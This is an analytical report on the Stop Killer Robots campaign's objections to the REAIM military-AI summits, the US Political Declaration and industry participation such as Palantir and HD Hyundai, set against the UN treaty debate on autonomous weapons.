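# Stop Killer Robots on REAIM, industry participation and non-binding military AI diplomacy

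## The campaign, the REAIM summits and the US declaration

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons systems, meaning weapons that, once activated by a person, select and apply force to targets without further human intervention. Since 2023 many governments have addressed the broader subject of military artificial intelligence (AI), mainly through voluntary texts. Three of these texts came out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. A fourth, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, is a United States initiative. The campaign objects to this diplomacy, arguing that guidelines nobody can enforce are no substitute for law, that protecting civilians must come before arms developers'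 profits, and that states should do this work in a forum that can produce a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pressed the first two arguments at the latest summit.

### The campaign and the weapons it opposes

The coalition formed in October 2012 and went public in April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator. Human Rights Watch's *New Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) stated the coalition's aim as a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The coalition now has more than 300 member organisations and academic partners in over 75 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. A steering committee of twelve groups leads it, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Several of the twelve also worked in the coalitions behind the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions,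 which probably helps explain why the campaign seeks a treaty.

The campaign now wants a more elaborate treaty than the ban it sought in 2013. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) proposes prohibiting some autonomous weapons systems and regulating all the others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies*, the prohibition would cover systems that people cannot meaningfully control, for example because nobody can limit where or for how long they operate, or because the type of target could change during an operation without human approval. It would also cover any system that targets people, even with a human in control, because such a system processes human beings as objects, which the campaign calls digital dehumanisation. Other systems would come under "positive obligations",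 rules on design, development and use that are meant to secure meaningful human control, which requires people to understand, limit and be responsible for each use of force.

Support for a two-tier structure has also grown among states, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But the first tier that states have been discussing covers only weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. The campaign's wider prohibition would also cover a weapon that reliably attacked only enemy soldiers, even though such a weapon might comply with that law.

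Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that applies force in response to sensor inputs, without an immediate human command. A person still decides to activate it, but for a period afterwards, the processing of sensor data determines exactly what it hits, when and where. Some weapons of this kind have existed for years, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots*, though with limits on their type, running time and area of operation. States have not agreed on a definition. In 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues, India, Japan and Singapore wanted to count only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, while most other states thought that selecting and engaging were enough. The choice affects how many existing weapons a future agreement would cover. Supporters of the narrower definition worry that the broader one would include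 guided missiles.

An AI decision support system, by contrast, analyses data and suggests targets or actions to a human, who formally takes the decision. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, by a Pentagon policy adviser and a legal adviser to the US Army (Steene and Jenks, 2023), treats the category as broad, with aids for leaders at every level, "from the battlefield to the boardroom". Because a person approves the strike, a targeting program of this kind falls outside the definitions above, and a treaty on autonomous weapons alone would not cover it. In practice, the difference from an autonomous weapon can narrow. Steene and Jenks describe automation bias, in which people over-trust a machine and agree with its recommendations by reflex, and an officer who approves every suggestion this way adds very little to what the software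 has already done.

### Non-binding texts and the two UN forums

A state takes on new legal obligations mainly by consenting to them. If it joins a legally binding instrument, such as a treaty or protocol, the other parties can hold it legally responsible for a breach. Endorsing a non-binding text is a political commitment, and breaking it may damage the state's reputation but violates no law. Existing law applies in either case. Steene and Jenks point out that the Political Declaration neither alters the obligations of the states that endorse it nor adds new ones, while the fundamental principles of the law of armed conflict apply to all states as custom. A government that deliberately attacks civilians with an AI-guided weapon therefore acts illegally regardless of what it has endorsed. If a government endorses the Declaration and then skimps on the testing it promised, that alone breaks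 a political commitment but no law.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that opened for signature in 1981, bans or restricts certain weapons. States add new weapons to it through protocols, which bind only the states that join them. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and a Group of Governmental Experts has led the work since 2017. Under its mandate, the group was to formulate elements of an instrument by the end of 2026 "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be legally binding. The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. A review conference in November 2026 was to decide what the group would do next.

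The UN General Assembly includes all 193 member states, each with one vote. Disarmament resolutions go first to its First Committee and then to the full Assembly, and they can pass over the objections of a minority. They are recommendations, not binding like a treaty, but the Assembly can use one to start treaty negotiations. Austria has sponsored resolutions on autonomous weapons there since 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced one on the wider subject of military AI in 2024, shortly after the second REAIM summit, and a further resolution led to a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026. That meeting was the first of its kind under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

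### The three REAIM summits

Host governments convene the REAIM summits and decide whom to invite, and companies, academics and civil society groups attend alongside states. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Dutch government reported about 2,000 delegates. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, the summit had two tracks. About 25 panels were open to the public, and representatives of 80 states met behind closed doors on the second day. The organisers did not invite Russia.

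At the end of the summit, 57 states, including the United States and China, supported a Call to Action. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse it. The endorsing states made modest commitments to continue a global dialogue on responsible military AI with a range of participants, build knowledge and share good practice. The Dutch government also announced a Global Commission, an expert body that would work out what responsible development and use require.

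South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. The programme had grown to three plenary panels and 47 breakout sessions, and Korean companies exhibited military AI in a hotel lobby, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Of the 96 countries present, 61 endorsed the outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). Its 20 points cover the effects of AI on international security, responsible use and future governance. They include a commitment, quoted in DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024), to keep "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement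 and control over the use of force.

China attended but did not endorse the Blueprint. India and Israel did not endorse it either, and Russia was again not invited. Accounts of China's reasons differ. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* says the main reason was the language on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that some observers suspect Beijing did not want to slow its military competition with the United States, and adds that China prefers UN-led frameworks to ones it sees as Western.

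The third summit, first planned for 2025, took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Eighty-five states attended, but only 35 endorsed the outcome document, Pathways to Action, at the time, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The number had risen to 40 three weeks later, when Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies published *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). By July, the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had 45 names. The United States and China are not on it, though at least one of them had supported every earlier REAIM document. Horowitz and Kahn note in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that both countries also sent substantially smaller delegations than they had to Seoul.

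The share of attending states that endorsed the summit text on the day fell from roughly seven in ten at The Hague to six in ten in Seoul and four in ten in A Coruña. The drop is smaller if later endorsements are counted. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint texts. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised the process, added that some were uncomfortable with policies more concrete than those in the earlier documents. States' decisions to endorse did not always match their positions on a treaty. Austria, the sponsor of the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, did not endorse the Call to Action in 2023 but endorsed the 2026 text.

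Pathways to Action mostly covers what countries should do within their own armed forces. Its 28 paragraphs include recommendations on legal reviews, risk assessments before deployment, testing, training, audit trails and clear chains of command. It describes REAIM as "a State-led, multistakeholder initiative" and addresses its recommendations to companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. One paragraph says that decision support systems should support human judgement, not replace it, with the degree of human involvement depending on the context. The Global Commission had published a report in September 2025 with five core recommendations. According to RSIS, the summit text included two of them but left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons decisions, a permanent dialogue mechanism and a central network of experts. The summit closed with no indication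 of whether there would be a fourth summit.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on 16 February 2023, the second day of the Hague summit. The declaration and the Call to Action do not refer to each other, and the declaration was more specific. Its 12 guidelines covered matters such as legal review, senior officials' oversight of high-consequence applications such as weapons, and safeguards in the systems. At that stage it was a US document, and the US government planned to seek comments on it from other states.

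The present version, from November 2023, has ten measures, followed by commitments by endorsing states to implement them, declare their support publicly and release "appropriate information" on what they have done. Under the original wording, in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, states would discuss how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI. The later text, a copy of which is in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), omits exports and an earlier reference to appropriate levels of human judgement. It says that personnel are to exercise "appropriate care" and have enough training to make "context-informed judgments". Like the REAIM documents, the Declaration covers far more than weapons, and Steene and Jenks mention payroll and recruitment among its subjects.

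Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first 32 states to endorse the US declaration on 1 November 2023. There were 54 by March 2024, when the State Department hosted a plenary meeting with participants from 60 countries. The law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that the endorsing states planned three working groups there, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. In October 2024 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, put the total at almost 60. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) lists Ukraine, Israel and New Zealand among the later endorsers.

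Just Security reports that the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025. Horowitz and Kahn, writing just after the A Coruña summit, refer to the Declaration's capacity-building as work "previously done". Neither account mentions a formal US withdrawal, so the text seems to remain in place as a statement of principle, without the meetings that were supposed to put it into practice. The Trump administration has moved away from the thinking behind the Declaration. In October 2025 the United States voted against the UN resolution on military AI, having supported its predecessor. The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and sets "any lawful use" as the limit on military use of AI.

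## Why the campaign says voluntary commitments are not enough

Stop Killer Robots criticized the US declaration as soon as it appeared. *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the declaration's commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in UN discussions, alongside a Russian proposal that also contained no new rules. Most of the campaign's criticisms concerned what the declaration left out, and the text supports some of these criticisms better than others.

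### What the declaration leaves out

The campaign mainly complained that the declaration did not prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control or weapons that target people. This is true of both the February 2023 text, which Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced almost in full, and the revised *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of November 2023. Every measure in both versions begins with "States should". The measure closest to excluding a weapon concerns legal compliance. Under the February text, states should take "effective" steps, such as legal reviews, so that they would only use military AI in line with their obligations. The November text changed "effective" to "appropriate" and dropped "only". A legal review may still stop a weapon that existing law forbids, such as one that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, but not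 the lawful anti-personnel weapons that the campaign also wants to ban.

The February text contained two provisions on human control that the campaign's statement does not mention. States were to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, and personnel were to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over military AI, including weapons. Neither provision was as strict as meaningful human control, and the November revision removed both. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes the loss of the nuclear provision to states that did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. The February text also said states should design military AI so that they could deactivate it if it behaved in unintended ways, whereas the November text listed deactivation only as one example of an "appropriate"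 safeguard. The campaign's complaint about human control therefore fits the final text better than the February text it was responding to.

The campaign also looked for limits on how long a weapon operates, over what area and with how much force, and found none in either version. Under both, military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses", but this restricts the task and not the circumstances. A state could define a drone's use as destroying armoured vehicles and still let it search a whole province for a week. The longer and wider the search, the less the person who launched the drone can foresee what it will hit.

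The campaign was less fair in complaining that the declaration did not express the need for predictability, understandability, explainability, reliability and traceability, because much of the substance is there even though the words are mostly absent. Under the February text, militaries were to use auditable methods, data sources and documentation, test each system throughout its life, and train people to understand what it can and cannot do. The November version added that methods and data should be transparent to defence personnel, and that training should reduce automation bias. Neither version deals with explainability, meaning whether anyone can find out why a system produced a particular result. And as Steene and Jenks explain, the audit measure does not require anyone outside a state's defence establishment to be able to examine a system.

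Nobody disputes that the declaration is non-binding. The campaign also said that it "permits" autonomous weapons. This overstates its legal effect, because a political text cannot authorise a weapon that existing law forbids. But governments that promise to use such weapons responsibly accept that they can be used responsibly, and the campaign rejects that premise for weapons that target people.

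### The joint proposal in Geneva

The campaign called the declaration a significant step backwards from what the United States had already proposed at the UN. *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), a paper by Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States for the Group of Governmental Experts, set out prohibitions as well as good practices. Under its prohibitions, states must not use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. They also must not design one to attack civilians, or to carry out attacks for which the human command would not be responsible. The six states also listed ways to reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target, including limits on the duration, area and scale of an operation, which the campaign had looked for in the declaration.

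The declaration is weaker on weapons than the joint proposal, but the proposal also fell well short of the campaign's demands. Its prohibitions restated existing law and did not cover weapons that target people as such. It presented limits on time and area only as measures that states "can" take. The proposal was not binding either, since the parties would only "intend to" implement it, as appropriate.

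The United States had not abandoned this position when it launched the declaration. By 13 March 2023, less than four weeks later, the same six states had submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which kept the prohibitions and made limits on duration, area and scale something for developers to consider. Under Article 7, the draft creates no legal obligation. The State Department told Breaking Defense, a defence news outlet, that the declaration was independent of the joint proposal and complemented it, because it dealt with military AI as a whole. The campaign had found a real difference between two documents, but the difference did not reflect a change in US policy on autonomous weapons.

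### The launch in The Hague and the advice to stay away

The campaign also complained that releasing the US declaration and the Call to Action at the summit's closing ceremony prevented participants from engaging with either in substance. For the summit itself the complaint seems fair, since the organisers had brought academics and civil society groups to The Hague to discuss responsible use. Governments had another chance to engage after the summit, and Depp describes most of the changes made by November as the result of haggling over individual words with the states that joined. Because that bargaining took place between governments, it probably did little for the campaigners and researchers who had been at the summit.

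The launch also came a week before a conference in Costa Rica at which 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent treaty negotiations. Ousman Noor, the campaign's government relations manager, saw the declaration as an attempt to undermine that effort. He called it "toxic" and, as Gizmodo reported, said "States should avoid it entirely."

Dozens of governments endorsed the declaration anyway, and endorsing it did not stop a state from supporting a treaty. Austria agreed to help chair one of the declaration's working groups while sponsoring the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. But Noor's suspicion had some basis. When Breaking Defense asked about the Costa Rica conference, the State Department replied that it was not the right time to negotiate a treaty and, in the same answer, offered the declaration as a foundation for discussing military AI.

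### From autonomous weapons to other military AI

In 2023 the campaign judged the declaration almost entirely as a text about autonomous weapons, but a year later it was also asking about other military uses of AI. In *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), published before the Seoul summit, Stop Killer Robots cited reports that Israel had used a decision support system to suggest people to strike in Gaza, and that the United States had used such systems to identify objects for targeting in Iraq and Syria. It wanted states to say whether this practice was acceptable and what the criteria for "responsible" use were. If they could not, it saw little value in the discussions.

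Stop Killer Robots made the argument most fully in its 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, which gave two reasons for treating decision support systems together with autonomous weapons. First, a program that produces a list of targets could become part of an autonomous weapon if a military connected it to a drone that strikes whatever is on the list. Second, Israeli personnel reportedly approved very large numbers of suggested targets quickly and with minimal checking, and the campaign argued that a strike after such nominal approval is not far from a strike by an autonomous weapon.

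These reports come from journalists and human rights researchers, chiefly +972 Magazine and Human Rights Watch, and outsiders cannot easily establish how much checking took place. This is also a difficulty for the declaration, which Israel endorsed in 2024. Its measure on training against automation bias addresses the problem the reports describe. But the endorsing states created no body to assess whether a member's targeting practice meets it, and each government decides what information to release.

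By the A Coruña summit in February 2026, Stop Killer Robots was calling for "laws – not guidelines" on military AI in general. Elizabeth Minor, its head of policy, wanted the tools discussed at REAIM to face the same legal scrutiny as autonomous weapons. She also warned that battlefield technologies often move into policing and border control. This demand is much broader than the campaign's original call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and less detailed. In its 2025 submission, the campaign mentions "other legal instruments" and says states would have to adapt the rules developed for autonomous weapons, but it doesn't set out what the new rules would prohibit. They would be hard to draft, because while a treaty can forbid a weapon that strikes without human approval, it is less obvious how it would define adequate approval, for example how long an officer must spend on each suggested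 target.

### The UN exchanges of June 2026

The two founders of REAIM brought the wider subject of military AI to the UN, and *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) traces the steps. In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to gather views on military AI, largely excluding autonomous weapons, and to write a report. In resolution 80/58 a year later, it convened a three-day informal exchange in Geneva to discuss the report.

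The Netherlands and South Korea had to keep the second proposal modest. Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry, writes in Small Wars Journal's *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (2026) that some delegations wanted confirmation that the meeting would not prejudge their national positions, and that somebody suggested a series of webinars instead. The meeting only had to produce a "factual summary". The Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, but Russia and the United States still voted against it. The US delegation repeated that it opposed global governance of AI at the UN.

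The United States then stayed away from the meeting of 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare reports that the options raised there ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the participants broadly agreed only that more consultations would be useful. South Korea suggested that states prepare follow-up steps for the General Assembly that autumn.

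The campaign again asked for strong rules through its youth wing, the Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026), which told delegates that "voluntary guidance alone will not be enough". It called for legal limits on the most dangerous uses of military AI and for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. It also asked for testing and auditability, which the US declaration already included. The disagreement over these technical practices is therefore narrower than the campaign's language suggests, but there is still wide disagreement over whether some uses should be illegal and whether anyone outside a defence ministry should be able to check compliance.

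### The case for voluntary texts

The State Department told Breaking Defense that a treaty negotiation would probably fail because states in the Geneva talks still had basic disagreements about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. Governments could apply the joint proposal immediately, it said. Officials also argued that any responsible treaty would first require states to clarify how existing law applies, so supporters of a treaty should back the proposal as an intermediate step.

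Voluntary texts are quicker to agree. The declaration gained its 54 endorsements in 13 months. The Geneva talks have lasted more than a decade, and in November 2026 they produced a plan to develop rules by 2028 but no firm commitment to restrain the weapons, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But governments that oppose a treaty cause part of the delay. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law, notes that a clear majority of states already favoured a binding instrument, but the consensus rule kept results modest. The United States was among the opponents, which weakens its case when it cites the lack of agreement.

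Its argument about scope is stronger, since the declaration covers decision support systems that a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out. But the declaration is vague as a result, because the same ten measures have to suit both a targeting program and a payroll system. Six of the ten contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks defend this wording by arguing that testing and safeguards should become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow. That is sensible engineering practice, but it leaves each government to decide whether its own measures are appropriate.

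Voluntary texts can also bring in states that refuse a treaty, beginning with the United States. Depp supports the declaration largely because it turned a lone American position into one shared by more than 50 countries, including Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom. But he argues that talking only to governments that already agree "does little to change behavior", so he wanted the United States to win over undecided states in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. The declaration's contents support his caution, because most NATO members were endorsing ideas they had already accepted. The article for the American Society of International Law describes the declaration as an international version of Pentagon and NATO texts, and Steene and Jenks trace its measure on bias to a Pentagon principle with a close NATO equivalent.

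The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, took a middle position on the day of the launch in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023). Michael Klare, a senior fellow there, found the principles "comprehensive and commendable", but warned that a state could endorse them, claim to follow them and then violate them "with impunity". His warning is fair for the promises on testing, training and oversight, but not for conduct that also breaks humanitarian law. Like the campaign, the association wanted treaty negotiations to begin, but it did not tell states to avoid the declaration in the meantime. Austria's conduct suggests that a state can endorse the declaration and still pursue a treaty.

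Nuclear policy offers some support for the idea that voluntary norms can later become law. The United States promised human control over nuclear weapons decisions in a 2022 policy review, and President Biden and President Xi affirmed the principle in November 2024. Congress then wrote a version of it into the defence act for fiscal year 2025, as the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records. The act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement of positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions. But this is a statement of policy in one country's law, not a treaty. It also owes little to the declaration, since the drafters had removed the nuclear provision a year before Biden and Xi met.

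### What endorsing states have changed

The State Department said in 2023 that the United States had committed to all the practices in the declaration and had published policies for carrying them out. The main policies were older than the declaration. The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles for AI in 2020 and a plan for implementing them in June 2022. In January 2023 it updated its directive on autonomous weapons, which generally requires senior officials to review such a weapon before development and again before fielding. The United States was therefore recommending its own practice to others, and these policies are not evidence that the declaration changed it. When the Pentagon largely dropped responsible AI from its strategy in January 2026, the declaration gave other governments no legal means of objecting. According to Klare, US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify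 targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Outsiders have little means of knowing whether its users had the training that the declaration recommends.

There is less evidence from the other endorsing states, though the declaration's working groups did begin to examine what compliance would involve. Canada led the accountability group, and *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, a paper written to support that group, covers decision support systems in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. The wider process then stopped in 2025.

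REAIM has a similar problem. Manoj Harjani's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (RSIS, 2025) criticises the Seoul text for offering no guidance on implementation and no institution through which states could commit resources. Harjani still thinks such norms are worth building, because a binding agreement may not come soon, if at all. But neither he nor Depp names an armed force that changed a weapon or a procedure because its government had endorsed a voluntary text. Some may have done so without announcing it, but most of the benefits that supporters claim are still only expected.

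Binding rules do not guarantee a change in practice either. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal before they adopt it. Harjani points out that only a few countries have the capacity for such reviews, and that the protocol does not specify how to do them. AI makes the reviews harder because it is a general-purpose technology that reviewers cannot examine as they would a missile. A treaty on military AI would face the same shortage of trained reviewers, and states would have to pay for the expertise, which the Seoul text did not fund.

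## The objection to companies helping to shape the rules

The companies that build military AI have much of the expertise that governments need to review it, and they have taken part in REAIM since the first summit. Stop Killer Robots objects to their role there. It explained this objection most fully before the 2024 Seoul summit, when it described REAIM as "also an industry event".

### The argument before Seoul

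Companies that develop military AI and AI-based weapons were going to take part in the REAIM summit, and an exhibition would show visitors how armed forces could use the technology. Stop Killer Robots argued that these companies have a "vested interest" in encouraging armed forces to adopt more automation and AI, and that the summit therefore gave prominence to the concerns of the military, defence and technology industries. The campaign also thought that the summit's slogan, "Responsible AI for a safer tomorrow", reflected a narrow view of both "responsible" and "safer", and it asked who would be safer.

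The campaign leaves the next step in its argument mostly implicit. People who build or buy a technology tend to ask how to adopt it well, such as how to test a targeting program and train the officers who use it. They have less reason to ask whether an army should use software to pick out people to kill. A summit could therefore agree on good testing standards without anyone seriously considering a ban. This matters to the campaign because it wants to prohibit weapons that target people, however reliably they work.

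At the A Coruña summit in 2026, Elizabeth Minor added a demand in the Stop Killer Robots press release. If REAIM was to create norms, she said, the "profit-driven interests of arms developers and highly militarised states" had to be secondary to protecting civilians and strengthening international law. This demand does not go as far as excluding companies, which could still attend a summit that put civilians first. But it is broader than the 2024 complaint because it also covers the interests of some governments.

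### The exhibition in Seoul

The host government's account supports the campaign's description of the Seoul summit. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said Korean companies used the exhibition to learn more about responsible military AI and "to promote their products and technologies" to visitors from around the world.

The shipbuilder HD Hyundai showed a model of Tenebris, a 17-metre uncrewed vessel for reconnaissance near enemy lines. It was developing Tenebris with Palantir, a US company that sells data analysis and targeting software to armed forces. Visitors could also try a virtual reality demonstration of a battlefield command system built around the vessel. Park (2024) reports in *HD Hyundai showcases USV technology at REAIM Summit* that the company wanted to show visiting governments the excellence of Korean naval ships. South Korea's foreign and defence ministers, whose ministries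 had organised the summit, came to inspect the model. This was a very good audience for an exporter, since 34 countries had sent ministers or vice-ministers.

Korea Aerospace Industries and the Agency for Defense Development ran the other two main booths, according to The Asia Business Daily's *HD Hyundai Showcases AI Unmanned Vessel 'Tenevriseu' at REAIM Senior-Level Meeting* (2024). They showed uncrewed air and land combat systems. Such systems can leave every decision to fire to a human operator, so the exhibits were not necessarily weapons the campaign wants to ban.

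The Agency for Defense Development is a state body, which complicates the complaint about industry. So does the presence of Navantia, a shipbuilder owned by the Spanish state, among the exhibitors in A Coruña. Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026) describes the digital system for ships that Navantia presented there. Governments that host these summits may want to sell military technology as much as private companies do, and keeping those companies out would not change that.

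### Attending, framing and drafting

There is much better evidence that companies attend these meetings than that they frame the debate or alter what governments sign, though the three claims are easy to conflate.

Companies have been prominent at all three summits, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, spoke at the first. They also appear at related events, such as the conference that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held in Geneva in June 2026, immediately after the UN exchange on military AI. The agenda in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) includes a Palantir demonstration called "Building blocks for AI Governance" and a panel with speakers from Microsoft and the arms makers Helsing and Kongsberg. Microsoft co-sponsored the event, according to UNIDIR (2026).

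In its 2026 statement *On the Creeping Normalisation of Palantir in AI Governance and Security Spaces*, Stop Killer Robots raised "serious concerns" about Palantir's growing presence in international forums on global security, AI ethics and governance. It said Palantir was not a neutral technology company and operated from ideological positions. Palantir has been open about its politics, and used its corporate X account to post a 22-point summary of a book by Karp, which DW compared to a political manifesto.

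Karp's speech in The Hague is the clearest example of a company trying to frame the debate at a REAIM summit. Sterling and van den Berg reported for Reuters that he said the use of AI in war had moved on from a "highly erudite ethics discussion". He argued that success on the battlefield now depended on identifying the right technology and implementing it, and that the West needed to realise that China and Russia understood this. In effect, he was saying that the debate had moved from whether to use AI in war to how to use it, and the campaign later complained of much the same shift. In Chatham House's *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment* (2023), a critic of this line of argument answered that "AI capitalism must be kept in check", partly because nothing prevents companies from supplying armed groups as well as states.

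In *Military demonstrations as digital spectacles*, Vanderborght and Nadibaidze (2025) studied how such companies present their products in promotional videos. The videos were for TITAN, a truck-mounted system that Palantir is building to help the US Army find targets, and Lattice, software from the US company Anduril that lets one person direct large numbers of uncrewed systems. They examined what each video demonstrated, who appeared in it, and how it portrayed people, machines, adversaries and war. In the main TITAN video, a Palantir engineer explains that the system shortens the time between detecting a target and firing at it. The video shows desert, forest, tundra and a ruined city, all without soldiers or civilians. Palantir's videos show targets as numbers and symbols on a screen, and do not acknowledge possible errors or the people a strike would affect.

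Vanderborght and Nadibaidze conclude that the companies use these demonstrations to claim authority on the future of war. The videos make war with AI look clean and precise, and the companies present it as necessary for the survival of Western democracies. This is close to what the campaign fears, but the study does not show that the demonstrations influence diplomats. The researchers examined videos, interviews and press reports from two companies and did not try to generalise from them. They also write that companies do not necessarily influence policies or debates directly. HD Hyundai's virtual reality show in Seoul seems to be a similar demonstration, but its effect on the delegates is unknown.

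Some military leaders also talk this way. Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, the chief of Spain's defence staff, told the A Coruña summit on its opening day that AI was "an operational and strategic necessity". He wanted armed forces to keep integrating it to maintain superiority, though he also called keeping a human in the loop a non-negotiable legal and moral requirement. A summit without companies would probably still have taken military adoption of AI as its starting point, because the armed forces attending had already decided to adopt it.

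The organisers also put the question of limits on the agenda. The programme in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Summit 2026* (2026) lists a discussion of whether states could draw specific red lines for military AI, and a talk on AI agents and the end of human judgement in lethal force. Each ran at the same time as five other sessions.

There is no public evidence that a company drafted or amended the texts that governments endorsed, which are the Call to Action, the Blueprint for Action and Pathways to Action. Companies did help with a separate document, the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain, which UNIDIR (2026) and the UN human rights office launched at A Coruña. It contains voluntary guidelines for companies. UNIDIR names Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation as collaborators, and has invited more companies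 to join the work.

The REAIM texts do not settle the matter either. Pathways to Action urges governments to involve industry more closely, which companies presumably welcome, but its safeguards, such as audit trails, are likely to make their products slower and more expensive to develop. Karp went further than the governments on one point. He said in The Hague that if an AI-assisted strike hit soldiers near a school or hospital, it should be possible to trace which data sources and inputs had contributed to the decision, and that this "should be mandated by law". The REAIM texts create no such legal duty. Such a rule might suit a company that already sold traceable software, but that would mean commercial interest does not always favour weaker rules.

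Companies could also influence a text without attending the summit, by persuading their own governments beforehand. In *OSTP National Priorities on AI*, a response to a White House consultation, Palantir wrote that it had contributed "extensively" to the debate on AI through public forums and earlier consultations. Harvard's Belfer Center points to the US Army's Detachment 201, a unit for technology executives that senior staff from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir have joined. Vanderborght and Nadibaidze cite research which found that the European Union relies on a small group of company representatives for expertise on military AI, and that these representatives then shape its regulation both formally and informally. None of this concerns REAIM directly, but if companies do most of their persuading at home, removing them from the summits would do little to reduce their influence.

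### The case for including companies

The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *FAQs* describe the purpose of Spain's summit as "not commercial, but political, ethical and technical". That may well be true of the organisers, but the South Korean ministry's account shows that exhibitors take booths for other reasons.

The better argument for involving companies is their technical knowledge. UNIDIR points out that companies' decisions about design, data, testing and support after deployment affect how reliable a system is and whom it might harm. Karp's example shows why this matters. A diplomat can propose that every targeting system keep records, but the engineers who build the system are more likely to know whether those records would let an investigator reconstruct a strike. Companies would also have to carry out much of what governments agree. In a report, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research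 institute, draws on the EU's AI Act to argue that involving a range of participants helps make the results of such talks relevant and possible to implement.

This is a good reason to consult developers on how to write a rule, but a much weaker reason to give them a say in what the rule should forbid. Engineers can explain how often a program mistakes a farmer for a fighter, but they have no special authority on the moral and political question of whether an army should use software to select people as targets at all.

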